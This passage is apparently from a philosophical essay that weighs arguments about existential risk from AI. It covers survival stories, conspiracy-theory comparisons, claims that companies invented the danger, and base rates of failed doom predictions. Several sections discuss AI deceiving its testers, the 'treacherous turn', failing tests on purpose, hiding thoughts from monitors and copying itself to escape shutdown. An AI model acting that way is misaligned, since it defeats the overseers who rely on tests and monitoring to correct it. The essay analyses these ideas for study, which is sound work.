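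Suppose instead that all ten arguments depend on a single premise with a 5 per cent chance of being true, and have no other weaknesses. They are then either all sound or all unsound, and the chance that at least one is sound is only 5 per cent.

The real arguments are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all ten share a premise with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the rest of each argument has an independent 10 per cent chance of being right. Each argument still has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, but the chance that at least one is sound is about 33 per cent. This figure cannot exceed the chance that the shared premise is true, because all ten arguments fail without it.

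Ruth might read one argument, find a mistake in it and conclude that they all fail. If the ten arguments are independent, her discovery only reduces the chance that at least one is sound from 40 to 37 per cent. If they all share a premise and she has shown that it is false, the chance drops to zero. So before she dismisses them all, she has to check whether the others contain the same mistake.

If ten arguments are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of being sound, it is more likely than not that they all fail, so Colin would be wrong to say that one must be right because there are so many. He would need 59 such arguments to be 95 per cent confident that at least one was sound. If they all rest on the same premise, and that premise has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound is no more than 5 per cent, however many there are.

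A 40 per cent chance that at least one argument is sound is also not a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, because each argument's conclusion is only that there is a serious chance of one. If "serious" means 5 per cent, the 40 per cent figure supports only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The true chance could be higher, since the real danger might be one that none of the ten arguments covers.

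### Asking how humanity survives

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question around and ask sceptics how humanity will survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
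- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that wants to destroy humanity.

They compare these stories to the slices in the common Swiss cheese model of accident prevention. Each slice has holes, but an accident happens only if the danger gets through every slice.

They think every story faces difficulties. AI progress would have to stay stalled despite the talent and money going into it, and even then, millions of human-level systems running the economy and weapons might be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. A ban would require rival companies and countries to stop racing each other. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control, which makes alignment harder. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, even though the people and shutdown switches it relies on sometimes fail.

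To estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, they multiply together the chances that each of the four stories fails, given that the previous ones have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50 per cent chance of success gets a 6.25 per cent chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each story 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent, and a strong optimist who gives each story 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent. The pessimist's answer is 6,561 times the optimist's, although their estimates of each story's chance of success differ only by a factor of nine.

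Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". That estimate covers the next few thousand years, so someone could accept it and still think the risk this century is much lower.

They also claim that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. But giving each story a 70 per cent chance of success, which isn't extreme confidence, brings the risk below 1 per cent. In their own example, someone who thinks the chance of a plateau is 80 per cent needs at least a 75 per cent chance of survival through alignment or oversight to keep the total risk to 5 per cent or less. They call this quite a strong attitude, but giving alignment and oversight a 50 per cent chance each is enough to reach 75 per cent. Whether these numbers are too optimistic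 depends on how serious the difficulties with each story are.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone who has no idea whether each layer of safety will hold, the structural relationships between the layers make the chance of destruction higher than it first appears. Dependence between layers could have a large effect. Suppose that each of four layers has a 50 per cent chance of failing. All four would fail 6.25 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but 50 per cent of the time if they always failed together.

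Some dependence seems likely. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the difficulties for alignment and oversight overlap, since an AI system in strategic conflict with humanity is harder both to align and to control. Their formula can account for this because it uses the probability that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. But people can easily forget that condition and estimate each story's probability of failure on its own, which would make the answer too low. Dependence makes it less likely that at least one of ten arguments is sound, but more likely that every layer of safety fails.

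Another criticism is that the estimates may be too high. In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) points out that Cappelen and colleagues may have missed some survival stories. They say little, for example, about a world with many superhuman AI systems, where humanity might survive because aligned systems restrain the others. Adding a fifth story with a 50 per cent chance of success would halve the 6.25 per cent estimate to about 3 per cent. Dung therefore treats their method as giving an upper bound on the chance of destruction. The traditional method, which estimates how likely the premises of an argument for doom are to be true, gives a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both.

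In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add this fifth story and accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This comparison seems too generous to their method, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of surviving superhuman AI.

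### Reversing the burden of proof

Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive and can't merely criticize the arguments for doom. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity could be saved. Colin might like this starting point because it lets him believe in doom until somebody persuades him otherwise, which would be blanket acceptance.

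The same reasoning works for dangers that nobody should take seriously. Someone could ask how humanity will survive the next large telescope, name four things that would have to go wrong, give each a 50 per cent chance out of ignorance, and conclude that the chance of extinction is 6.25 per cent. The result would also depend on how they divided up the question. If Cappelen and colleagues had treated the two plateaus as one story, giving every story a 50 per cent chance would have produced 12.5 per cent. An estimate made this way depends more on the number of stories than on how dangerous AI is.

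Cappelen and colleagues don't rely on ignorance, because they give specific reasons to doubt each story, and a sceptic can examine those reasons. So theirs isn't a blanket argument, although people can easily use it as one. Whether it is fair to demand a survival story depends on what the sceptic has claimed. Huang says there is no chance of the world ending by 2030, so it is reasonable to ask him why. But someone who says only that the second species argument is bad doesn't have to explain how humanity will survive.

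### What it takes to examine each argument

Swoboda and colleagues took three popular arguments against worrying about extinction from AI and assessed each separately. They wrote each one out as premises and a conclusion, then evaluated the premises.

The Distraction Argument claims that talking about existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. Its main premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and leads companies and politicians to focus on the future. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each of these effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. For example, the governor of California signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk. Even if the argument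 were sound, it would only be a reason to talk about something else, and wouldn't show that the risk is small.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness or malice. People should work on those failings anyway, the argument goes, so there is little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues think the argument contains an important truth but doesn't justify its conclusion, because finding out which failings matter most might require studying those scenarios.

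According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, refuse it access to weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances are unpromising, because a superintelligence would anticipate a shutdown and might copy itself elsewhere. Deciding not to build it is more promising, but developers may not recognize the danger in time or agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined.

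They conclude that none of the three arguments is a compelling reason to discount existential risk from AI. This result is modest, because they chose the arguments for popularity rather than strength, and refuting three objections to a claim doesn't make the claim true. Their reply about the later checkpoints also assumes that a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. A reader who doubts that AI will ever be so capable won't find this reply convincing, and will also doubt three of AI Impacts' ten arguments.

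All this took seven researchers and a full academic paper. AI Impacts gives 20 counterarguments to its ten arguments and says these are only a selection. Ruth and Colin are unlikely to examine them all with the same care. They could save a lot of work by starting with the premises that several arguments share. For example, a well-supported answer about how capable AI will become would help them judge at least three arguments.

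### Separate premises or whole worldviews

Case-by-case assessment assumes that people can take the arguments apart. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel doubts that this is easy in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She read Yudkowsky and Soares's book alongside the opposing case that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. She found each case compelling on its own but struggled to take both seriously at once, although she trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument. She likens the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that the two camps hold different worldviews, made up of assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values. Because these parts interlock, a faulty one can be hard to spot from outside.

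If Samuel is right, particularists have underestimated how hard their task is. Suppose an AI system deceives its testers. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology may see an ordinary fault that engineers will fix, while someone who expects doom may see an early sign of catastrophe. They would assign the same test result different likelihood ratios, and neither could judge an argument based on it without first judging their own background assumptions.

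In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) provide some evidence about how separable the parts of the arguments are. They analyzed episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with many scientists and technologists. Three large language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI and their supporting premises. The models sorted the premises into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in 9,182 pairs, looking for "root" disagreements that did not depend on any other disagreement.

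Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40 per cent concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts and 19 per cent present facts, although present facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. Only 11 per cent concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but one of their root disagreements is about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Four of their other disagreements depend on that one. The study also found 70 causal mechanisms in the two sides' arguments about existential risk, so the class is much more varied than the phrase "AI doom" suggests.

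The podcast's guests talk mostly about science and technology, so the study may understate how much values matter to other people. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to add at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which suggests that the models extracted the arguments well but does not show whether they classified the disagreements accurately.

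These results support Samuel's view only in part. Values seem to matter less than her account suggests, at least among the podcast's guests. Disagreements are connected, as they are for LeCun and Yampolskiy, but people can still identify the question on which several of them depend. Samuel herself recommends picking each story apart, which would be pointless if the parts were inseparable. Many people also don't fully accept either story. Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from superintelligence at 99.5 per cent, and the opposing camp expects no real catastrophe as long as society takes sensible precautions, so someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent agrees with neither.

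It makes sense to weigh premises before whole arguments. Someone who learns that AI is likely to improve suddenly should become more confident in every argument that relies on sudden improvement.

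## How far AI-risk arguments resemble conspiracy theories

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) compares belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, to belief in a conspiracy theory. The comparison covers people who expect AGI to bring paradise as well as people who expect it to kill everyone. Heaven admits that the analogy isn't perfect. MIT Technology Review ran the essay in a series on conspiracy theories. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reposts part of the essay under a headline that calls this fear "just another conspiracy theory", and the headline may be all that someone like Ruth sees.

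David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. When Heaven suggested to him that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger replied that the real article of faith was that AGI won't happen. Since each side accuses the other of relying on faith, it is fair to check both for the features of conspiracy theories. A shared feature counts against a claim only if it makes the claim less likely to be true.

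### Noordhof's four features

Noordhof, a philosopher at the University of York, thinks that some conspiracy theories have features that make it wrong to believe them unless the evidence is good enough to overcome those features. He calls this view sub-category generalism, and he lists four such features:

1. Conflict with a well-supported official story. Governments sometimes have information that other people lack, and they have to answer for the accounts they give. If the relevant experts also support the official account, a rival account needs substantial evidence.
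2. Conflict with most of the relevant experts, provided that they reached their views fairly independently. The experts needn't be very reliable (early weather forecasters weren't), but they are usually more reliable than a believer's other sources.
3. Counterevidence neutralisation. Believers adjust the theory whenever evidence goes against it and never test the adjustment. The theory would then survive whether or not it was true, so its survival is no reason to believe it.
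4. Lack of explanatory constraint. The theory explains events by people's hidden motives, and such explanations are so easy to invent that one will always be available.

Noordhof blames believers only if they are at least dimly aware of these features. If a patient's trusted doctor tells him that the government is hiding a problem with vaccines, the patient may be blameless for believing it. Colin might have a similar excuse if he heard about AI risk from a scientist he had good reason to trust.

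These reasons for suspicion mostly don't depend on there being a conspiracy, so they could also apply to AI-risk arguments and to denials of AI risk.

### A secret plot

Philosophers usually define a conspiracy as two or more people working towards some end and hiding what they are doing. Most AI-risk arguments don't allege one. Companies racing to build powerful AI do so openly and often boast about it. The closest thing to a plot in these arguments is the idea that a future AI system might hide its real goals until people can no longer stop it. But this is a forecast about a machine, whereas conspiracy theories are usually attempts to explain something that has already happened.

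Theories about secret plots are suspect mainly because people are bad at keeping secrets. They get careless, or decide they have more to gain by going to a newspaper. Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have a lot to gain and little to lose by exposing it. Dentith agrees that if a theory alleges a highly defectible conspiracy and nobody has come forward, that is a reason for suspicion. A single AI system has no accomplices who could expose it, so this reason doesn't apply, but there is also no accomplice who could confirm the story.

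People can deny AI risk without alleging a conspiracy. Yann LeCun's view that human extinction is very unlikely, for example, doesn't require one. But some sceptics do allege that AI companies made up the danger for their own ends.

### Conflict with the authorities

Harris defines a conspiracy theory partly by its opposition to epistemic authorities, and two of Noordhof's features also concern it. AI-risk arguments used to have this feature. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put people on the "lunatic fringe" and that people at conferences still rolled their eyes at it in 2010. Yudkowsky's argument stayed much the same, but by 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction.

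This feature does make a claim less likely to be true when the authorities are better placed to know. Someone who dismissed AI risk in 2005 because nearly all AI researchers did had a decent reason, but experts are now divided, so that reason has largely gone. Expert opinion still doesn't provide an equally good reason to accept the risk, partly because of Noordhof's independence condition. According to Heaven, many engineers at the leading AI companies grew up reading Yudkowsky online. Their agreement with him is therefore weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached his view independently.

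Extreme claims do worse on this test than moderate ones. More experts must reject Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent chance of catastrophe than reject the claim that the chance is serious, because anyone who thinks the chance is trivial also rejects his figure. Likewise, more experts must reject Huang's zero than the claim that the chance is small.

### Explaining away the evidence

A view is self-sealing if its holders count apparent evidence against it as neutral or even as support. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, gave Heaven an extreme example. Members of People Unlimited, an Arizona community, believed they were immortal. When some members died, including two founders, the others concluded that those who died must have done something wrong, and that every death was really a suicide.

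Explaining away evidence can be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers suspected an unknown planet before they doubted the law of gravity. Noordhof would consider this legitimate because it led to a new, checkable prediction. Astronomers pointed a telescope at the predicted part of the sky and found Neptune. A conspiracy theorist who says that missing evidence shows how good the cover-up was could also look for traces of the cover-up, but often doesn't.

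Heaven thinks that believers in AGI make this mistake. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, they pushed back their predictions of when AGI would arrive and didn't consider that it might be unattainable. This isn't a very good example, because one disappointing model is weak evidence about later ones, and a later date is a normal response to slower progress. It would be a fault if they kept moving the date without ever becoming less confident. Heaven makes a better point that claims about AGI are hard to refute because people can't agree on what it is. AI-risk arguments can avoid this problem by naming specific abilities, such as designing a virus or breaking into a bank's computers.

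Denials of AI risk can be self-sealing too. Suppose an AI company reports that its system deceived the people testing it. A sceptic might dismiss that report as marketing, yet might have taken a report of perfect behaviour as showing that the fears were silly. No report from the company could then worry him.

### Odd details and hidden motives

Many conspiracy theories begin with details that the official account doesn't explain. Noordhof doubts that these details give the theories much support, because one can always start from a strange detail and work backwards to somebody's intentions. People do this when they gossip about their friends, and sensible people treat the result as an interesting idea rather than something to believe.

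An improbable event isn't necessarily evidence of a plot. If Colin wins a fair lottery, something very unlikely has happened. But a rigged lottery would have been just as unlikely to make him the winner, unless he has reason to think a cheat would favour him in particular.

Most AI-risk arguments reason from general claims about powerful AI to a forecast, rather than from odd details. Some people do read sinister intentions into a chatbot's strange remark, which has the same weakness as gossip. Arguments about superintelligence can also be too unconstrained if they assume an AI so clever that it can do anything, because such an AI fits any story.

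Explanations by motive may be easier to test for AI than for people. Noordhof accepts such explanations when a great deal of observation supports them. Researchers can run the same AI system a thousand times and change one detail each time, which they can't do with a politician. If the system lies only when lying would help it complete a task, that is much better evidence about its goals than a single odd remark.

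Denials that depend on motives are harder to test in this way, because "They only say it for the attention" could explain almost any warning.

### A community that rewards belief

Heaven found that researchers who take AGI for granted talk as if they know something he doesn't, but none of them could tell him what it was. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at staff meetings. Shannon Vallor, a technology ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks it flatters people to imagine themselves giving birth to "machine gods".

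People who want to build AGI get these rewards as much as those who fear it. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds the same basic pattern of prophecy in accelerationists, who want superintelligence as soon as possible, and in people who are wary of it. Scepticism has had social rewards too, since the eye-rolling that Legg remembers must have made it embarrassing to take AGI seriously.

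If a community rewards a belief, the number of believers becomes weaker evidence for it, because some of them would have believed it even if it were false. But that doesn't make the belief less likely to be true than it was before anyone counted the believers. For example, cycling is healthy, even though members of cycling clubs encourage each other to think so.

### What suspicion justifies

Dentith lists three suspicious features besides defectibility. A theory may be mature (it has been around for a while without gaining any support), recurrent (it repeats a story that has already failed), or fantastical. Ruth accuses AI doom of being fantastical with the phrase "science fiction". So does the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker, who describes existential risk from AI as a "ghost story" (quoted in Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

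The worry is old enough to be mature. Alan Turing said in a 1951 radio broadcast that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. But maturity also requires a lack of new evidence, and the premise that AI will become very powerful has gained a lot of support since then.

Dentith distinguishes weak suspicion, which people can have before anyone investigates a theory, from strong suspicion, which usually requires an investigation. Both can justify calling a theory "unwarranted", which can mean either that nobody has enough evidence for the theory yet or that it is false. Weak suspicion supports only the first meaning. In 1972 many journalists probably thought the Watergate story was a poorly supported conspiracy theory, and the evidence may have been weak at that point.

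For Dentith, weak suspicion is mainly a reason to investigate other theories first. This seems slightly too lenient. If suspicious theories turn out to be true less often than others, suspicion lowers a theory's probability, even if it doesn't make the theory probably false. Suppose 5 per cent of used cars have a serious hidden fault, but 15 per cent of unusually cheap ones do. A buyer should be more careful with a cheap car, although it probably has no such fault.

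Dentith adds that two or more suspicious features together can justify strong suspicion. Ruth might say that AI doom is both fantastical and recurrent, since people have predicted the end of the world many times. Dentith would still want someone to re-examine a recurrent story if it came with new evidence or arguments.

Noordhof is stricter. He thinks people can know they shouldn't believe a theory with the features he describes, even if no one has investigated it. But he also distinguishes not believing a theory from believing it is false. On either view, a resemblance to conspiracy theories might justify Ruth in not believing that AI will cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't justify her in asserting that AI won't cause one.

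### Sceptical theism and the treacherous turn

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, raises a more specific worry about self-sealing. He compares a step in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for AI risk to sceptical theism, a defence of belief in God.

Many people think that suffering is evidence against the existence of a perfectly good, all-knowing and all-powerful God. Such a God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't.

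Sceptical theists reject this last step. They say that people know little about what goods there are and what those goods require, so people's failure to see God's reason is no evidence that there isn't one. In the same way, a baby's failure to see the point of a vaccination is no evidence that it has none.

Critics object that this reasoning proves too much. Suppose a walker finds a child tied to a tree, bleeding badly. If any suffering might serve some unknown good, it is hard to see how the walker could know he should help. The critics think he should help, and that sceptical theism must be wrong if it implies he can't know this.

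Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that repeatedly testing an AI in a closed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, might not reveal whether it is dangerous. A dangerous AI might understand the test and behave well until it was too strong to stop, and only then reveal its real goals. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The AI might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. This resembles the sceptical theists' argument that apparently pointless suffering may have a point, because both appeal to a mind whose plans people may be unable to understand.

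Danaher thinks Bostrom's reasoning could lead in two opposite directions. If an AI could hide its abilities, the systems of 2015, such as IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might already have been waiting for their chance. One could find this absurd and conclude that Bostrom's reasoning needs revising. Danaher compares it to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people sensibly ignore in everyday life. Or one could accept the reasoning and conclude that people should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and perhaps stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, and he says legitimate concerns about AI risk can survive his criticism.

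The comparison with Hume seems unfair to Bostrom, because the sun doesn't behave differently when people are watching, while restaurants often do when they expect an inspector. Suspicion about Watson was absurd simply because there was no sign it could plan such a deception. Nor does it follow that research should stop, because a test that can't rule out a danger doesn't show how likely the danger was before the test.

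### Weak evidence or none

Bostrom's point is an ordinary warning about a flawed test as long as good behaviour still counts as weak evidence of safety, but the view starts to look self-sealing if good behaviour is no evidence at all.

Suppose Colin thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system is dangerous. A dangerous system would pass a safety test 90 per cent of the time, because it is good at pretending, and a safe one would pass 99 per cent of the time. Colin should lower his estimate only to about 18.5 per cent if the system passes, but raise it to about 71 per cent if it fails.

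Passing is therefore weak evidence of safety, while failing is strong evidence of danger. This asymmetry is reasonable, but if a failure would make Colin more worried, a pass has to make him at least slightly less worried. This is because his credence before the test has to equal the average of the two credences he might have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. He can't treat a system's lies as evidence of danger and also say that its honesty shows nothing, or shows how cunning it is. Likewise, if good behaviour reassures Ruth, bad behaviour should worry her.

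Ten passes would lower Colin's credence to about 9 per cent if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a system that recognises one test is likely to recognise the next. Restaurant inspectors solve this problem by turning up unannounced, and AI testers could use tests that a system can't distinguish from ordinary work.

People in 2026 can also compare many systems of different abilities. If AI systems tend to become deceptive as they become more capable, some should try to deceive people before they are good at it. Bostrom accepts that there may be a brief moment when an AI first thinks of deceiving people, but thinks it might quickly hide this. Häggström says that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, already showed signs of skill at deception, in one case involving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He calls such instances isolated and relatively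 harmless, but they are still some evidence of danger. A long series of more capable systems that never tried to deceive anyone, even when they had no way of knowing they were being tested, would be evidence of safety.

Researchers can examine an AI's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Bostrom suspects that a clever enough AI would disguise its thoughts if it knew people were monitoring them. But doing so is presumably harder than behaving well, so if a good internal examination finds nothing wrong, that should be more reassuring than good behaviour alone.

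The treacherous turn blocks only one kind of reassurance. As Danaher explains, Bostrom's argument also assumes that the first superintelligent AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Decades of stalled AI progress, or rival systems that always stayed roughly level with each other, would count against this premise even if nobody trusted the systems. The treacherous turn has no bearing on arguments about misuse.

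### Whether companies invented the danger

Ruth may have heard that AI companies made up the risk of extinction to sell their products or avoid regulation. Heaven hints at something similar at the end of his essay, where he suggests that if AGI has puppet masters, they are the people in Silicon Valley who promote it hardest.

Companies have conspired to mislead the public before. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more evidence. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, that AI companies use a different strategy, distracting politicians from present harms by talking about future ones.

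Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in the development of new language models, but none of them paused. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. He also says Musk had used distraction before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

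This evidence is consistent with a plot, but also with executives being sincerely worried and not wanting to stop while their rivals carried on. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives saw how powerful the story was and used it than that they held a secret meeting.

If the claim is that executives secretly agreed to spread a fear they didn't share, it is a conspiracy theory on most definitions. Häggström uses the term for suggestions that people raise safety concerns on purpose to distract from real issues. The claim could still be true, but it does poorly on several of the tests above. It explains public statements by hidden motives, and it can explain any statement if warnings count as hype and reassurances count as attempts to avoid regulation. Participants would also have good reason to defect, since a former employee with proof could sell the story. Kayser-Bril cites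 no leaked document or witness.

The idea of catastrophic AI risk also predates the AI companies, which may have spread it but didn't invent it. Turing's warning came decades before any of them existed. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 that soon devoted itself to preventing an AI catastrophe, and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI began.

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely checked what technology executives had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. Lovely reasoned that if talk of extinction served their interests, their leaders should have been eager to spread it. Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had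 called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven.

Lovely also looked at what executives reportedly said in private, where they should sound more relaxed if the warnings were a marketing trick. He cites the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote in a book that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg reportedly didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that the founders' concern is usually genuine.

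This is good evidence against a plot by the whole technology industry, but weaker evidence about the companies mainly accused. As Lovely acknowledges, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to extinction. His best evidence about them is how their statements changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, before OpenAI was founded. In November 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he said that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The change wasn't entirely consistent, because he had signed the statement about extinction six months earlier. Still, if warnings were mainly a way to sell products, one would expect more of them as companies had more to sell.

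Häggström points out that publicity for AI safety could draw attention away from AI ethics, the field that studies problems such as bias and deepfakes, or could make people more interested in both. He describes two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that AI ethics received substantially more attention and resources after the surge of publicity about extinction that spring, though other causes might explain the increase. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing problems in AI ethics. Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, says that neither study is conclusive. But both are evidence against the accusation that the warnings distract from AI ethics, which Swoboda and colleagues also found largely unsupported.

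### Interests without a plot

A weaker version of the accusation is more plausible. People can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still mention it more often when it helps them, without lying or conspiring with anyone. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, told Heaven that hype is "a lucrative strategy for tech firms". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, which could be true even if all of them were sincere.

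Lovely also explains what AI companies say by their interests, but he thinks those interests mostly push them to play down the risk. In his account, as the companies grew, pressure from investors and lawyers and the threat of regulation led their founders to talk less about extinction. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill on AI safety, which would be odd if they wanted people to be frightened.

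If interests can explain both warnings and reassurances, the weaker version risks becoming another explanation that fits everything. To avoid this, its supporters need to say in advance which companies would gain from which message. A reader of Lovely's article offered an example from a paper on open-source AI. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned software platform that depends on open-source development, argued against regulating open-source AI. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that companies shouldn't release the most powerful models openly, a policy that would also limit competition from free rivals. On this theory, companies that sell access to the most powerful models should warn about extinction more than companies that give models away or sell chips to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Meta and Nvidia in roughly this way. But sincere differences of opinion could also produce this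 contrast, since worried people may prefer to work for companies that share their worries.

Even if the weaker version is right, it explains only why some people talk about extinction more than others. Ruth could use it to discount Altman's warnings, but she would then have to discount Huang's reassurances too. It would not give her a reason to discount Turing's warnings, because he had no AI company to promote.

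## Failed predictions of doom as a base rate

Ruth can also dismiss predictions of AI doom without asking who benefits from them. People have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and it hasn't, so she might expect the latest prediction to fail too. Harris made a similar argument from the failure of past conspiracy theories.

The best version of this argument is probably *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a history by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium. It begins after the First World War, when politicians and writers suddenly began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, predicted in Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly from the air. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then long-lasting radioactive fallout, then a nuclear winter in which soot would block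 the sun. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s, and in 1972 *The Limits to Growth* warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials or poison the world. Later, people feared that global warming would make the planet uninhabitable, and now they fear AI.

Landau-Taylor thinks these scares followed a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it became extreme enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then claim, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. This pattern is more useful than a list of failures because it identifies the step where past predictions went wrong, from "possible" to "soon", and readers can check whether an AI-risk argument makes the same mistake. Landau-Taylor thinks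 the popular ones do, but he also says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

### From a record to a probability

If people have made 100 predictions of technological catastrophe and all of them have failed, the simplest estimate of the chance that the next one will come true is zero. That is clearly too low, just as someone who tosses a coin twice and gets two tails shouldn't conclude that heads is impossible. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the critics' point that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but admits that this is only mildly comforting.

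Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this problem. It assumes that all the predictions in a class have the same unknown chance of coming true, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible before anyone looks at the record. If s out of n predictions have come true, the chance that the next one will is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in 100 predictions, this is 1/102, or about 1 per cent.

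Now suppose Ruth finds evidence that is 20 times likelier if the prediction about AI is true than if it is false. Her odds go from 1 to 101 to 20 to 101, a credence of about 17 per cent. She should still think the prediction will probably fail, but most people would call a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe serious. She would not have reached that figure if she had treated the record as a reason to ignore the evidence instead of only as a source for her prior.

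A sceptic might doubt that any evidence for AI risk has a likelihood ratio as high as 20, since many failed predictions also came with impressive arguments. If half of all false predictions come with an argument as convincing as the one Ruth has read, that argument has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 and raises her credence only to about 2 per cent. To justify a larger increase, she needs evidence that failed predictions usually lacked, such as experiments that confirm a specific claim about how AI systems behave.

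The 1 per cent prior may also be too low, because the 100 failures may not be independent. According to Landau-Taylor, Ehrlich was also a chief organiser of the campaign that spread the theory of nuclear winter. If the 100 predictions amount to only ten separate ones, Laplace's rule gives a prior of 1 in 12, and the same evidence would raise Ruth's credence to about 65 per cent.

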